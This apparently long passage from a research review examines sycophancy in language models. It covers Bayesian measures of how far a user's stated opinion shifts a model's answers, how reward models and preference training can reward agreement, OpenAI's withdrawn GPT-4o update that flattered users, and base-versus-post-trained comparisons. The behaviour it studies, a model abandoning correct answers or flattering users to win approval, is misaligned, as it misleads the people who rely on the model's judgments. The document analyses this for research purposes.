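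P*(X|E) = P(E|X) P(X) / [P(E|X) P(X) + P(E|not X) P(not X)]

Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance that a negotiation will end in a deal. It also estimates that a certain remark occurs in 60% of negotiations that succeed and 30% of those that fail. By Bayes' rule, its estimate should rise to 57% after the remark. If it answers 75%, its *Bayesian error*, the gap between the two figures, is 18 percentage points. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the negotiation ended, so it also works for judgments with no outcome to check, such as essay grades.

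Atwell and colleagues then asked again for the probability of X given E, adding either that a person with a common first name believed X or that the user did. The table shows the average shifts in log-odds toward X.

| Model | Adding a named person's belief | Changing that person to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 |
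| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

All six models gave the user's belief extra weight. The extra weight roughly tripled the odds in the smallest Llama model but raised them by only about 7% in Claude. Counting it as sycophancy assumes that the user is no better a judge than a stranger. That assumption is reasonable for these tasks but doubtful when the user is a manager who has hired people for years.

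A more serious limitation of the Bayesian error is that P* gives the user's opinion no weight, because E includes only the new detail about the situation. A model that started from P* and then moved exactly as far as a reliable user's opinion justified would count as less rational. Atwell and colleagues report that the user's opinion increased the error when the model's estimate was already too high, and usually reduced it when the estimate was too low. The increase was inevitable, because they were looking at cases where the opinion raised the estimate further.

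The study also tested ways to make the models more consistent. Correcting the initial probabilities against known outcomes, and carrying the correction through to the later probabilities, reduced Bayesian error but barely changed the user's extra influence, which went from 0.62 to 0.61 in Llama 3.2 3B. Further training reduced that influence more in Llama 3.2 1B. BayesSFT trained the model to imitate its own most consistent answers, and BayesDPO trained it to prefer the more consistent of two answers. Both reduced Bayesian error, and the user's extra influence fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with BayesSFT and to 0.41 with BayesDPO.

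However, the named person's influence rose from about zero to 0.66 after BayesSFT. The model had mostly learned to follow a stranger almost as readily as the user. The training was not meant to teach this, since it used the same target probabilities whether or not anyone had given an opinion.

### When the probabilities are unreliable

BASIL's measure is only as reliable as the probabilities that models state, and these were often inconsistent before anyone gave an opinion. The typical Bayesian error ranged from 20 points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral, and adding the user's opinion changed it by at most 6 points. The sampling method also affected the results for Llama 3.2 1B. When Atwell and colleagues took five random samples instead of one fixed answer, the user's extra influence on that model dropped from 1.16 to 0.35.

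Models' stated attitudes can also conflict with their choices. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts more trustworthy than algorithms. But when the models saw both advisers' performance and had to bet on one, they chose the algorithm more often, even though the two had performed equally well.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) estimates a model's stance from its ordinary replies instead of asking it for numbers. Two judge models read a reply and estimate what a person who wrote it would pay for a bet on the claim. They do the same for the user's message. The score is 100 times the slope of the reply estimates against the user estimates, in log-odds, so a score of 20 means that replies move about a fifth as far as the user's stance does. In conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored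 about 1 and GLM-5.2 scored 28. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, those scores rose to 19 and 70.

This method also gives the user's stance no weight as evidence. To justify that, Botas and colleagues chose public questions on which a user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and they removed prompts that contained new evidence. The method would not work for the manager, whose opinion may well reflect things the model can't see. Botas and colleagues also point out that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could score well.

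### Do models give experts more weight?

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, added one line to exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, attributing an answer to a person at one of four levels of expertise. They tested 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The table shows, in percentage points, how the line changed the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on medical questions. Without the line, the model answered 54.3% of them correctly.

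| Who endorses the answer | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

Rank clearly matters here, but the prompts don't state how often each person is right, so we can't calculate whether a loss of 35.6 points is excessive. Following a physician lowers accuracy when the experimenter has made the physician wrong, but might raise it in a hospital. The first-year student's result is harder to defend, because the model became less likely to choose the right answer when the student endorsed it. That would make sense only if such students did worse than chance.

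The pattern is also less regular in some other models. On algebra questions, Phi-4 gained 23.6 points when a high-school student endorsed the right answer and 23.2 when a professor did. Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as others, but they read the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the models write out their reasoning.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them that up to nine friends, experts or language models had all chosen the same answer. On reading-comprehension questions, when nine experts all gave the wrong answer, the tested models agreed with them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when nine language models did. Friends had about as much influence as language models. Even the 16.0% overstates the language models' influence, because the tested models got 10%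 to 12% of these questions wrong without any opinions in the prompt.

The experimenters made every group right only half the time, which on a yes-or-no question gives a likelihood ratio of 1. But they didn't tell the models this, and real experts do better than chance. In Llama 3.3 70B, nine mistaken experts shifted the log-odds toward their answer by 7.97. By Bayes' rule, that would be the right response to nine independent experts who were each right about 71% of the time. The corresponding figure for nine language models is 60%. Neither estimate seems absurd, though experts who learned from the same textbooks are not really independent.

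A prompt has to state a source's record to test whether models discount sources they know to be unreliable. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, the sources were right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and their influence rose with their stated accuracy. However, the questions had up to ten options. A source that is right 20% of the time on a ten-option question does twice as well as chance, so even the weakest source deserved some weight. A stricter test would use a source that is right 10% of the time on such questions, which should have no influence. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

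A source's influence also depends on how it presents its evidence. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined how six reasoning models combined four sources, each of which would have 25% of the influence under equal weighting. A source that made a bare claim had no more than 25%, while one that presented a valid method and statistics had 77% to 92% in marketing and public health.

Some models can also act on stated reliability almost perfectly. For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which a model decides three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The rules specify how the partner behaves and what each action costs, so the best choices can be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three choices correctly in 96.9% of scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62.3%. In 36 pairs of histories, Sonnet always changed its choice when the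 evidence justified a change and kept it otherwise, but both choices were correct in only 86.1% of pairs. After a partner's failure, for instance, it switched to a more protective contract than the evidence warranted.

These studies mostly show that influence rises with expertise or reliability. But claimed expertise made little difference in Wang and colleagues' first-person prompts, and base models already have some of the preference for credible sources.

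### Changes to right and wrong answers

Researchers often distinguish *progressive sycophancy*, in which a model changes a wrong answer to a right one under pressure from the user, from *regressive sycophancy*, in which it changes a right answer to a wrong one. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions, and found progressive changes in 43.52% of cases and regressive ones in 14.66%. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) focuses on the regressive kind because a change to a right answer is not clearly an error.

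Neither label shows whether the model moved too far, because both depend on the correct answer, which the model didn't have. In the worked example, the fall from 0.7 to 0.61 was correct even if A turns out to be right. A model that just copies its user also makes a progressive change whenever the user corrects a wrong answer.

Accuracy doesn't identify the cause either. A model that always adopts the user's answer is exactly as accurate as its users, so its accuracy would fall from 90% to 60% if its users' accuracy did, even though the model hadn't changed. Fanous and colleagues found the highest regressive rates when the user's objection cited a source. A citation looks like stronger evidence than a bare objection, so a model that weighs evidence could make these mistakes too.

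A low rate of regressive changes may also mean that a model is stubborn. Shapira and colleagues tested models on questions split evenly between those the models had initially got right and wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source instead, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus deferred less to users, but it also distinguished less between a user and a better source.

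### Excess can have several causes

Measuring an excess accurately doesn't establish its cause. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, sampled models' answers 50 or 100 times per question and later suggested a different option. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7.0% of the time when its sampled answers had all been the same and 77.2% when they had varied. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 5.5% and 21.9%. Guo and colleagues call switching from a unanimous answer "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to post-training, though they acknowledge they didn't compare base models with instruction-tuned ones.

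Bayes' rule predicts that a model will change its uncertain answers more often than its confident ones. A tendency to copy the user would produce the same pattern, because any influence more easily reverses a slight preference. Abandoning a nearly certain answer because of one unsupported suggestion looks excessive, but it doesn't show that approval-seeking is the cause.

Shapira and colleagues tested approval-seeking more directly by telling models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's mistaken belief had about the same influence in both cases. They also checked that the models could use this information, with a separate task in which one choice earned points only if the user received the response. The similar influence in both cases is evidence against a tendency to agree only when the user will see the answer.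 But a model that learned to agree during training might do so even when the user won't see the answer, and they also told the models in both cases that only correctness would count.

Suppose the manager's record justifies raising the essay's rating from 5 to 5.6, and the model gives 6.5. Copying or approval-seeking could explain all of the extra 0.9. Even a rating of exactly 5.6 wouldn't prove that the model had weighed the manager's record, because a weak pull toward any 7 in the prompt could produce the same rating.

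## How human feedback rewards agreement

If approval-seeking explains part of that extra 0.9, the most commonly suspected source is preference optimization, in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons and then scores the assistant's replies.

Suppose a developer asks people to choose between pairs of replies, each written to a manager who has shared their rating of an essay. In each pair, one reply agrees with the manager and the other gives a lower rating, but the two are otherwise equally good. Suppose also that people choose the agreeing reply 56% of the time.

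The developer trains the reward model so that the difference between two scores predicts which reply people will choose. The usual formula, the *Bradley–Terry model*, treats this difference as the log-odds of the choice. A 56% preference becomes a reward gap of:

log(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24

The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. If training finds the best possible trade-off, the result for each reply is:

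new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / temperature)

The temperature here sets the strength of the penalty, not how randomly a model picks its words. At a low temperature the penalty is weak, so the reward counts for more. DPO aims for the same result. The table shows how often the assistant would agree with the manager after training, for one essay where it agreed 20% of the time before training and another where it agreed 1% of the time.

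| Temperature | Starting from 20% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 10% |

So a slight preference in people's comparisons of two replies can become the model's usual behaviour. The reward adds the same amount to the log-odds in both columns (2.4 in the last row), so approval-seeking learned this way would also overturn loosely held answers more often than firm ones. The test with an objecting user is therefore less decisive than it first seemed, because it assumed that approval-seeking would overturn even firm answers.

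### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this kind of training makes a model agree more with false beliefs if and only if e^(reward / temperature) is higher on average for the starting model's agreeing replies than for its correcting ones.

With gentle optimization, whether training increases agreement depends on which kind of reply has the higher average reward. With strong optimization, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose that correcting replies all score 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 3, for an average of 0.3. At a temperature of 2 (gentle optimization), training would lower the rate of agreement from 20% to 17%. At a temperature of 0.5 (stronger optimization), it would raise the rate to 58%, because the model would learn to write the agreeing replies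 that score 3.

The effect of gentle training depends on the average log-odds that people choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one, so a majority for agreement isn't enough to make the model agree more. If people choose agreement 60% of the time in nine kinds of pair but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average is slightly negative, and gentle training would make the model agree less.

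Raters may prefer a reply that agrees with a false belief because they find it kinder, or because they hold the belief themselves. The second reason is especially likely when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as would happen if the manager graded the model's answers about the manager's own 7. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that data collected this way produces more sycophantic models, but they haven't tested it.

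Their analysis also gives a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief:

penalty = temperature × log(average of e^(reward / temperature) for agreeing replies / the same average for correcting replies)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the 56% example, the penalty is 0.24, which exactly cancels the gap. This penalty keeps the model closer to what ordinary training would have produced than any other way to stop agreement from rising. However, it requires a reliable detector of agreement, and the researchers did not train a model with this penalty.

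They checked how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and the corrections did on the rest.

The researchers then used *best-of-N sampling*, which generates N replies and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N produced more sycophancy on questions where agreement scored higher, and less on the others. Whether a reward model makes an assistant more sycophantic overall therefore depends on the mix of questions.

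### What people reward

The best-known evidence that human feedback rewards agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked five assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They added a sentence such as "I really like the argument", "I really dislike the argument" or "I wrote the argument", and had GPT-4 judge whether the comments became more positive. The assistants were more positive about texts the user liked or had written, and more negative about texts the user disliked. For example, Claude 2 said an argument about why the sun looks white from space was strong when the user liked it, but said it rested on a flawed premise when the user disliked it.

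This is closer to the essay example than most of the experiments so far. The prompt with "I wrote the argument" is particularly useful because it contains no verdict to copy, and an unknown user's authorship is hardly evidence of quality. The remaining explanations are approval-seeking or the ordinary convention of being gentle with an author, which a model could learn from text. But the experiment measured the tone of comments, and an assistant can be nicer about an essay without giving it a higher mark.

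To see what people reward, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected to train assistants. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user. A statistical model then used these features to predict which reply people had chosen, and it was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

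With everything else equal, a single feature changed the chance that people would prefer a reply by at most about 6 percentage points, hence the 56% in the example. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, though people also favoured truthful replies. Views included preferences as well as beliefs, so a reply that respected a request for vegetarian recipes could count as a match. Some of the effect may therefore come from people preferring replies that do what the user asked.

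A further experiment used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. The lack of explanation may account for that figure more than agreement does. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

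Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers were not the users who held the false beliefs, so the responses were not flattering them. A rater who can't tell a good argument from a bad one can reward agreement without enjoying flattery.

### Agreement that is sometimes right

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, examined whether the agreement that people reward is inappropriate. They used a language model to grade how far each reply in HH-RLHF and two other sets of human comparisons validated the user's claim, and whether the claim deserved it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

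| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is a preference for agreeing with people who are right, which weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a reward model trained on comparisons where agreement wins mostly when the user is right could still learn that agreement is good in general.

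The datasets' results also differ widely for users who are wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena's +23.4 fits the conjecture about people who rate replies to their own prompts, as its voters do. But the three projects recruited different people, gave them different instructions and compared different models, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each model gave the correct answer its highest score. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. One from the Allen Institute for AI favoured wrong suggestions 58% of the time and correct ones 99.6% of the time, a clear lean toward the user. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, favoured wrong suggestions 63% of the time but correct ones only 60%, so any suggestion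 seems to have confused it.

Fein and colleagues did not trace this lean to human choices, and it may have another source. Reward models usually start as language models, and they read the user's message before they score the reply. A reward model could score a 7 highly because the manager's 7 is in the prompt, or because it treats the manager as a reliable source. An assistant trained on those scores would learn to seek approval by agreeing with users, even if the scores came from the reward model's anchoring and no rater had ever rewarded agreement.

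### Mixed effects of optimization

Sharma and colleagues found that stronger optimization against a reward model did not increase every kind of sycophancy, so reward models do not simply favour it. They measured biased comments on texts, wrong answers that followed the user's suggestion, and *mimicry*, in which the assistant repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

Biased comments and mimicry increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. In an older assistant with 52 billion parameters, biased comments and wrong answers increased, while mimicry showed no clear trend. Best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model reduced both wrong answers and mimicry. Both fell further when the researchers used the same reward model but put a request for truthful answers before the conversation.

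Biased comments were the only kind of sycophancy that increased in both training runs. This suggests that human feedback may affect praise more consistently than it affects factual answers, though there were only two runs. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training had probably contributed to it, and that the reward model had at least not removed it.

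### Agreement that nobody asked for

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters to compare responses, but this does not necessarily remove the reward for agreement. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) analysed the preferences of a model following a written constitution that discouraged sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those preferences still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

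Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed how written guidelines can reward agreement. They asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong.

The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B on these rubrics, and other copies on rubrics that rewarded the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. This gap was small, but it had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 and was in the same direction for all 20 values. However, the researchers had picked values likely to produce such a gap, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

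For comparison, the same team raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models just by putting a profile of the user before the message. Someone else's profile made little difference, which suggests that the match between profile and user matters more than the presence of a profile. Jain and colleagues' study of student profiles lacked this control.

Preference training can make a model more likely to give in to users even when the training data doesn't reward agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. They asked questions that the model answered correctly and then objected with messages such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12%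 of the time before direct preference optimization (DPO) and 32% of the time after it.

In the DPO data, about 5.9% of preferred replies endorsed the user's position, compared with 6.4% of rejected ones. The obvious explanation, that preferred replies agreed with users more, therefore does not hold. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred reply just 10.6% of the time. Users corrected a fact in only 11 examples in the dataset, and in those both replies complied.

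Blank and colleagues traced the rise to the models that had written the replies. In nearly half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's replies would be better. Qwen3-32B also capitulates 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. The student apparently learned from the contrast to resemble the larger model in general, including its tendency to capitulate, which hardly appears in the data.

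When the researchers trained only on these pairs, the student capitulated 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, making the small model's replies the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 students with different pairs of teachers, the log of the ratio of the teachers' capitulation rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Training a student only to imitate the preferred replies produced less than half of the increase. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not help, presumably because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

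A rise in sycophancy during preference optimization doesn't show that anyone preferred sycophantic replies. The rise may still have originated in human approval, if that is how Qwen3-32B learned to capitulate. Another possibility is that the student learned to follow instructions better, since several of the objections included an order for the model to correct itself.

The study measured only capitulation on factual questions, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the one comparison that bears on copying, every model capitulated more often when the objection also named a wrong answer. Copying predicts this, but an objection that names an alternative is also slightly better evidence than one that doesn't.

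### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term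 feedback.

Before release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

The case supports the view that flattery is learned, because the model's behaviour changed after its training changed, while users presumably kept sending much the same messages. The positive user tests also fit the idea that people approve of replies that flatter them. But the case isn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison with a version without the thumbs-up signal.

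The GPT-4o update is much weaker evidence about anchoring. Suppose GPT-4o originally rated the essay 5 without seeing a rating and 6.5 after seeing the manager's 7, and the update made it more generous to everyone, raising those ratings to 6 and 7.5. Users would find the new version more flattering, but the manager's opinion would still move the rating by 1.5 points. To find out whether the update had increased that effect, OpenAI would have needed to compare the two versions on the same texts with and without the user's rating. OpenAI reports no such test in its accounts of the update.

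### Learning agreement by imitation

A model might also learn to agree without any approval signal, by imitating polite conversation. People soften bad news and avoid contradicting each other, so a model that imitates them may learn to do the same.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this using only supervised fine-tuning. They took 3,667 message pairs from real conversations, rewrote the assistant's replies in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

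The warm models made about 7 percentage points more errors than the originals on ordinary factual and medical questions, and 11 points more when the user stated a false belief. So most of the increase was unrelated to the user's opinion, and only about 4 points look like extra agreement. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on colder versions of the same replies, the change in errors ranged from 3 points more to 13 points fewer, so fine-tuning itself is an unlikely cause.

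This shows that imitating a friendly style can increase agreement. It doesn't show that imitation alone could create the tendency, because all five models had already been through post-training. Learning to be warm may have strengthened habits they had learned from earlier human feedback.

Human ratings can also influence a model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI says the example replies it uses for SFT come from people or existing models. If an existing model learned to agree from human ratings, a new model trained to imitate it can learn to agree without being trained on any ratings. This makes it harder to rule out preference optimization as a cause of sycophancy, even though *Don't Blame The Preferences* finds that models are already nearly as sycophantic after SFT as after preference optimization.

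A cleaner test would train two copies of a base model using only example replies written by people. One copy would learn from polite replies that correct the user's mistakes, and the other from equally polite replies that leave them uncorrected. If only the second copy moved toward the manager's 7, imitation would be enough to teach agreement, and politeness alone would not be the cause.

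## Comparing models before and after post-training

Researchers can run the same prompts on a base model and on the assistants later made from it. If the base model already moves toward the manager's 7, preference optimization can't be the reason. Some developers also publish a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model, from each stage of training, so researchers can see where a behaviour first appears.

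The reverse inference is weaker because a behaviour that appears only after post-training may come from training on human approval, but it may also come from imitating example conversations, learning to follow instructions, or learning to answer in the requested format.

### An early dispute about base models

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic wrote prompts in which a user states an opinion and then asks the model a question about it. In one example, a user named Mark says he values research on interpreting language models, and asks whether the model agrees that most such research is on the wrong track. Large models usually sided with the user, about as often with no RLHF as with a lot of it.

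The following year, the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same question sets on OpenAI's base models and found almost no such tendency. The base model davinci gave the agreeing answer an average probability of about 54%, where 50% would be neutral. Matching the closing words of Anthropic's prompt more exactly raised this to 57%, but slightly lowered the figure for another base model. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly favored the user's view.

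Some readers doubted that Anthropic's model with zero steps of RLHF was a true base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had started RLHF from a model trained to behave as if it had just read fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, and that training might have taught it to agree with users. Perez replied that the 2022 study had not used that step. The difference may instead come from the two companies' training texts, since people agree with each other much more on some websites than on others.

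More recent base models fall between the two earlier results. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested three of them on Perez's questions, and they sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time. These percentages exclude replies with no clear stance, so they aren't strictly comparable with either earlier result.

### The same push on a loose and a firm answer

Yao and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise partly because most studies count changed answers. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu 3 (which starts from the Llama-3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Each lineage consists of a base model and the models developers trained from it. For OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, they could also test the checkpoints after SFT and after DPO.

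The questions came from four multiple-choice datasets. Each question appeared once on its own and then with one extra sentence, such as "I think the answer is B." The researchers wrote 40 such sentences and used each one twice per question, once naming the right option and once a wrong one. They read the model's probabilities for the option letters just before it answered and used them to calculate two measures. Firmness is the log-odds lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, and push is how much the suggestion reduced that lead.

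Suppose a base model prefers A to B with a firmness of 2, or odds of about 7 to 1. The post-trained model also prefers A, but with a firmness of 8, or odds of about 3,000 to 1. A user then suggests B, with a push of 3 on both models. The base model now favours B by about 3 to 1, while the post-trained model still favours A by about 150 to 1. Even if post-training had doubled the push to 6, the post-trained model would still answer A. In that case, a researcher who counted changed answers would conclude that post-training had made the model more resistant, although the user's influence had doubled.

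Post-training makes models much firmer. It increased the typical lead of a model's answer over its second choice by a factor of two to twenty, depending on the model family and the dataset. Accuracy rose much less. On the MMLU exam, Qwen2.5 scored 71% and Mistral 58% both before and after post-training. Size mattered less than post-training. In the plain prompt format, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base model had a typical lead of 3.5, compared with 5.0 for the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model.

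To compare suggestions fairly, the researchers divided the questions each model answered correctly into five equal groups by firmness. Within each group, they could compare how far different sentences pushed the model toward the same wrong option.

### What a mention already does

Merely naming the option accounted for much of the effect. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of "A professor who specializes in this topic said the answer is B", and between a third and three quarters of the effect of "I insist the answer is B", which had the largest effect.

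The bare mention is therefore the baseline for every other sentence. In the base models, a stranger who is nearly always wrong had about as much influence as a bare mention, and a professor or the user's own opinion added only about 1 to the log-odds. After post-training, the professor and the user added between 2 and 4 in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but still only about 1 in the Llama-3.1 family. In every lineage, the unreliable stranger now had slightly less influence than a bare mention.

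This is good evidence that copying accounts for a large share of what looks like deference in short multiple-choice tests. It may not account for the whole floor, because a reader might wonder why anyone would single out option B and take the mention as a hint.

Yao and colleagues found that base models rank sources much as their post-trained versions do. They based this on ten comparisons between sentences, such as whether a professor's statement outweighs a bare mention and whether "I insist" outweighs "I think the answer might be". Across the datasets, the base model and its released post-trained version agreed on which sentence outweighed the other in 196 of 200 cases. But post-training reordered some of the sentences in the middle of the full rankings, so this agreement doesn't mean those rankings were nearly identical.

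One of the ten comparisons fits poorly with the approval-seeking explanation. Models gave more weight to the user's insistence than to the professor's plain statement, and base models generally did the same, before any approval training. Preferring the user over an expert is therefore not enough to show that a model learned to please people.

This preference also depended on the format and the model. When the researchers labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", OLMo-2's base model gave the professor more weight than the user. Larger models also favored the professor more. In instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, the user's advantage in log-odds fell from +0.25 in the smallest model tested to −1.8 in the largest. In the base models, it fell from +0.5 to −0.5. Better weighing of evidence would produce this shift, whereas a stronger tendency to seek the user's approval would increase the user's advantage.

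### Objections after the model has answered

The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered correctly, writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The researchers could test this on only three base models because the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

The base models gave up almost none of their firmest answers and at most 20% in every other firmness group, except that Qwen2.5 exceeded 20% in its two least firm groups. The released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers, and Llama-3.1 gave up nearly all of them. The released models also gave up between 6% and 52% of their firmest answers. In these model families, giving in to a bare objection is therefore largely a result of post-training.

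Human approval may still not be the cause. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the model backed down most often after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced the rate. Tülu 3 could have learned to back down by imitating its example conversations, without any reward for agreement. In OLMo-2, however, the rate grew at every stage.

When the user instead replied "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched to B on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came before the question, it changed only 12% to 52% of their answers. In most of these models, the firmness of the original answer now did little to prevent a switch. Every OLMo-2 checkpoint after the base model changed all of its firmest answers, while Qwen2.5's released model changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

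Yao and colleagues describe this as compliance rather than weighing of evidence, which is a reasonable reading for the models that switched regardless of firmness. But some of this behaviour came before post-training, since Llama-3.1's base model also abandoned about half of its correct answers at every level of firmness.

### Two opposite results from counting changes

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned models from five families. It uses seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers and a planted earlier answer from the assistant. The table covers questions that a model answered correctly without the cue and, with the cue, either answered the same way or switched to the answer the cue favoured.

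| Family | Base model switched | Instruction-tuned model switched |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 3,173 (0.3%) | 5,953 of 12,686 (47%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 of 3,987 (1.6%) | 5,222 of 16,458 (32%) |
| Mistral-7B | 95 of 1,437 (6.6%) | 5,626 of 11,290 (50%) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 of 3,707 (7.6%) | 7,146 of 11,046 (65%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 of 10,248 (54%) | 3,677 of 15,583 (24%) |

Four of the five base models almost never followed the cues, and the researchers conclude that post-training largely shapes how susceptible models are to them. For OLMo-2, which they tested at every stage, most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning.

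However, those four base models had only an eighth to a third as many usable cases as their post-trained versions, perhaps because they handled the prompts badly. A model that answered A to everything would be right on about a quarter of four-option questions, and no cue would change its answer. Gupta and colleagues don't report whether their base models did this, but it does happen. When *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested base models on moral disputes, OLMo 3 cleared the person telling the story in 99.7% of cases and SmolLM3 in 0.2%. Each model gave almost the same label every time, so their answers contain almost no information about sycophancy.

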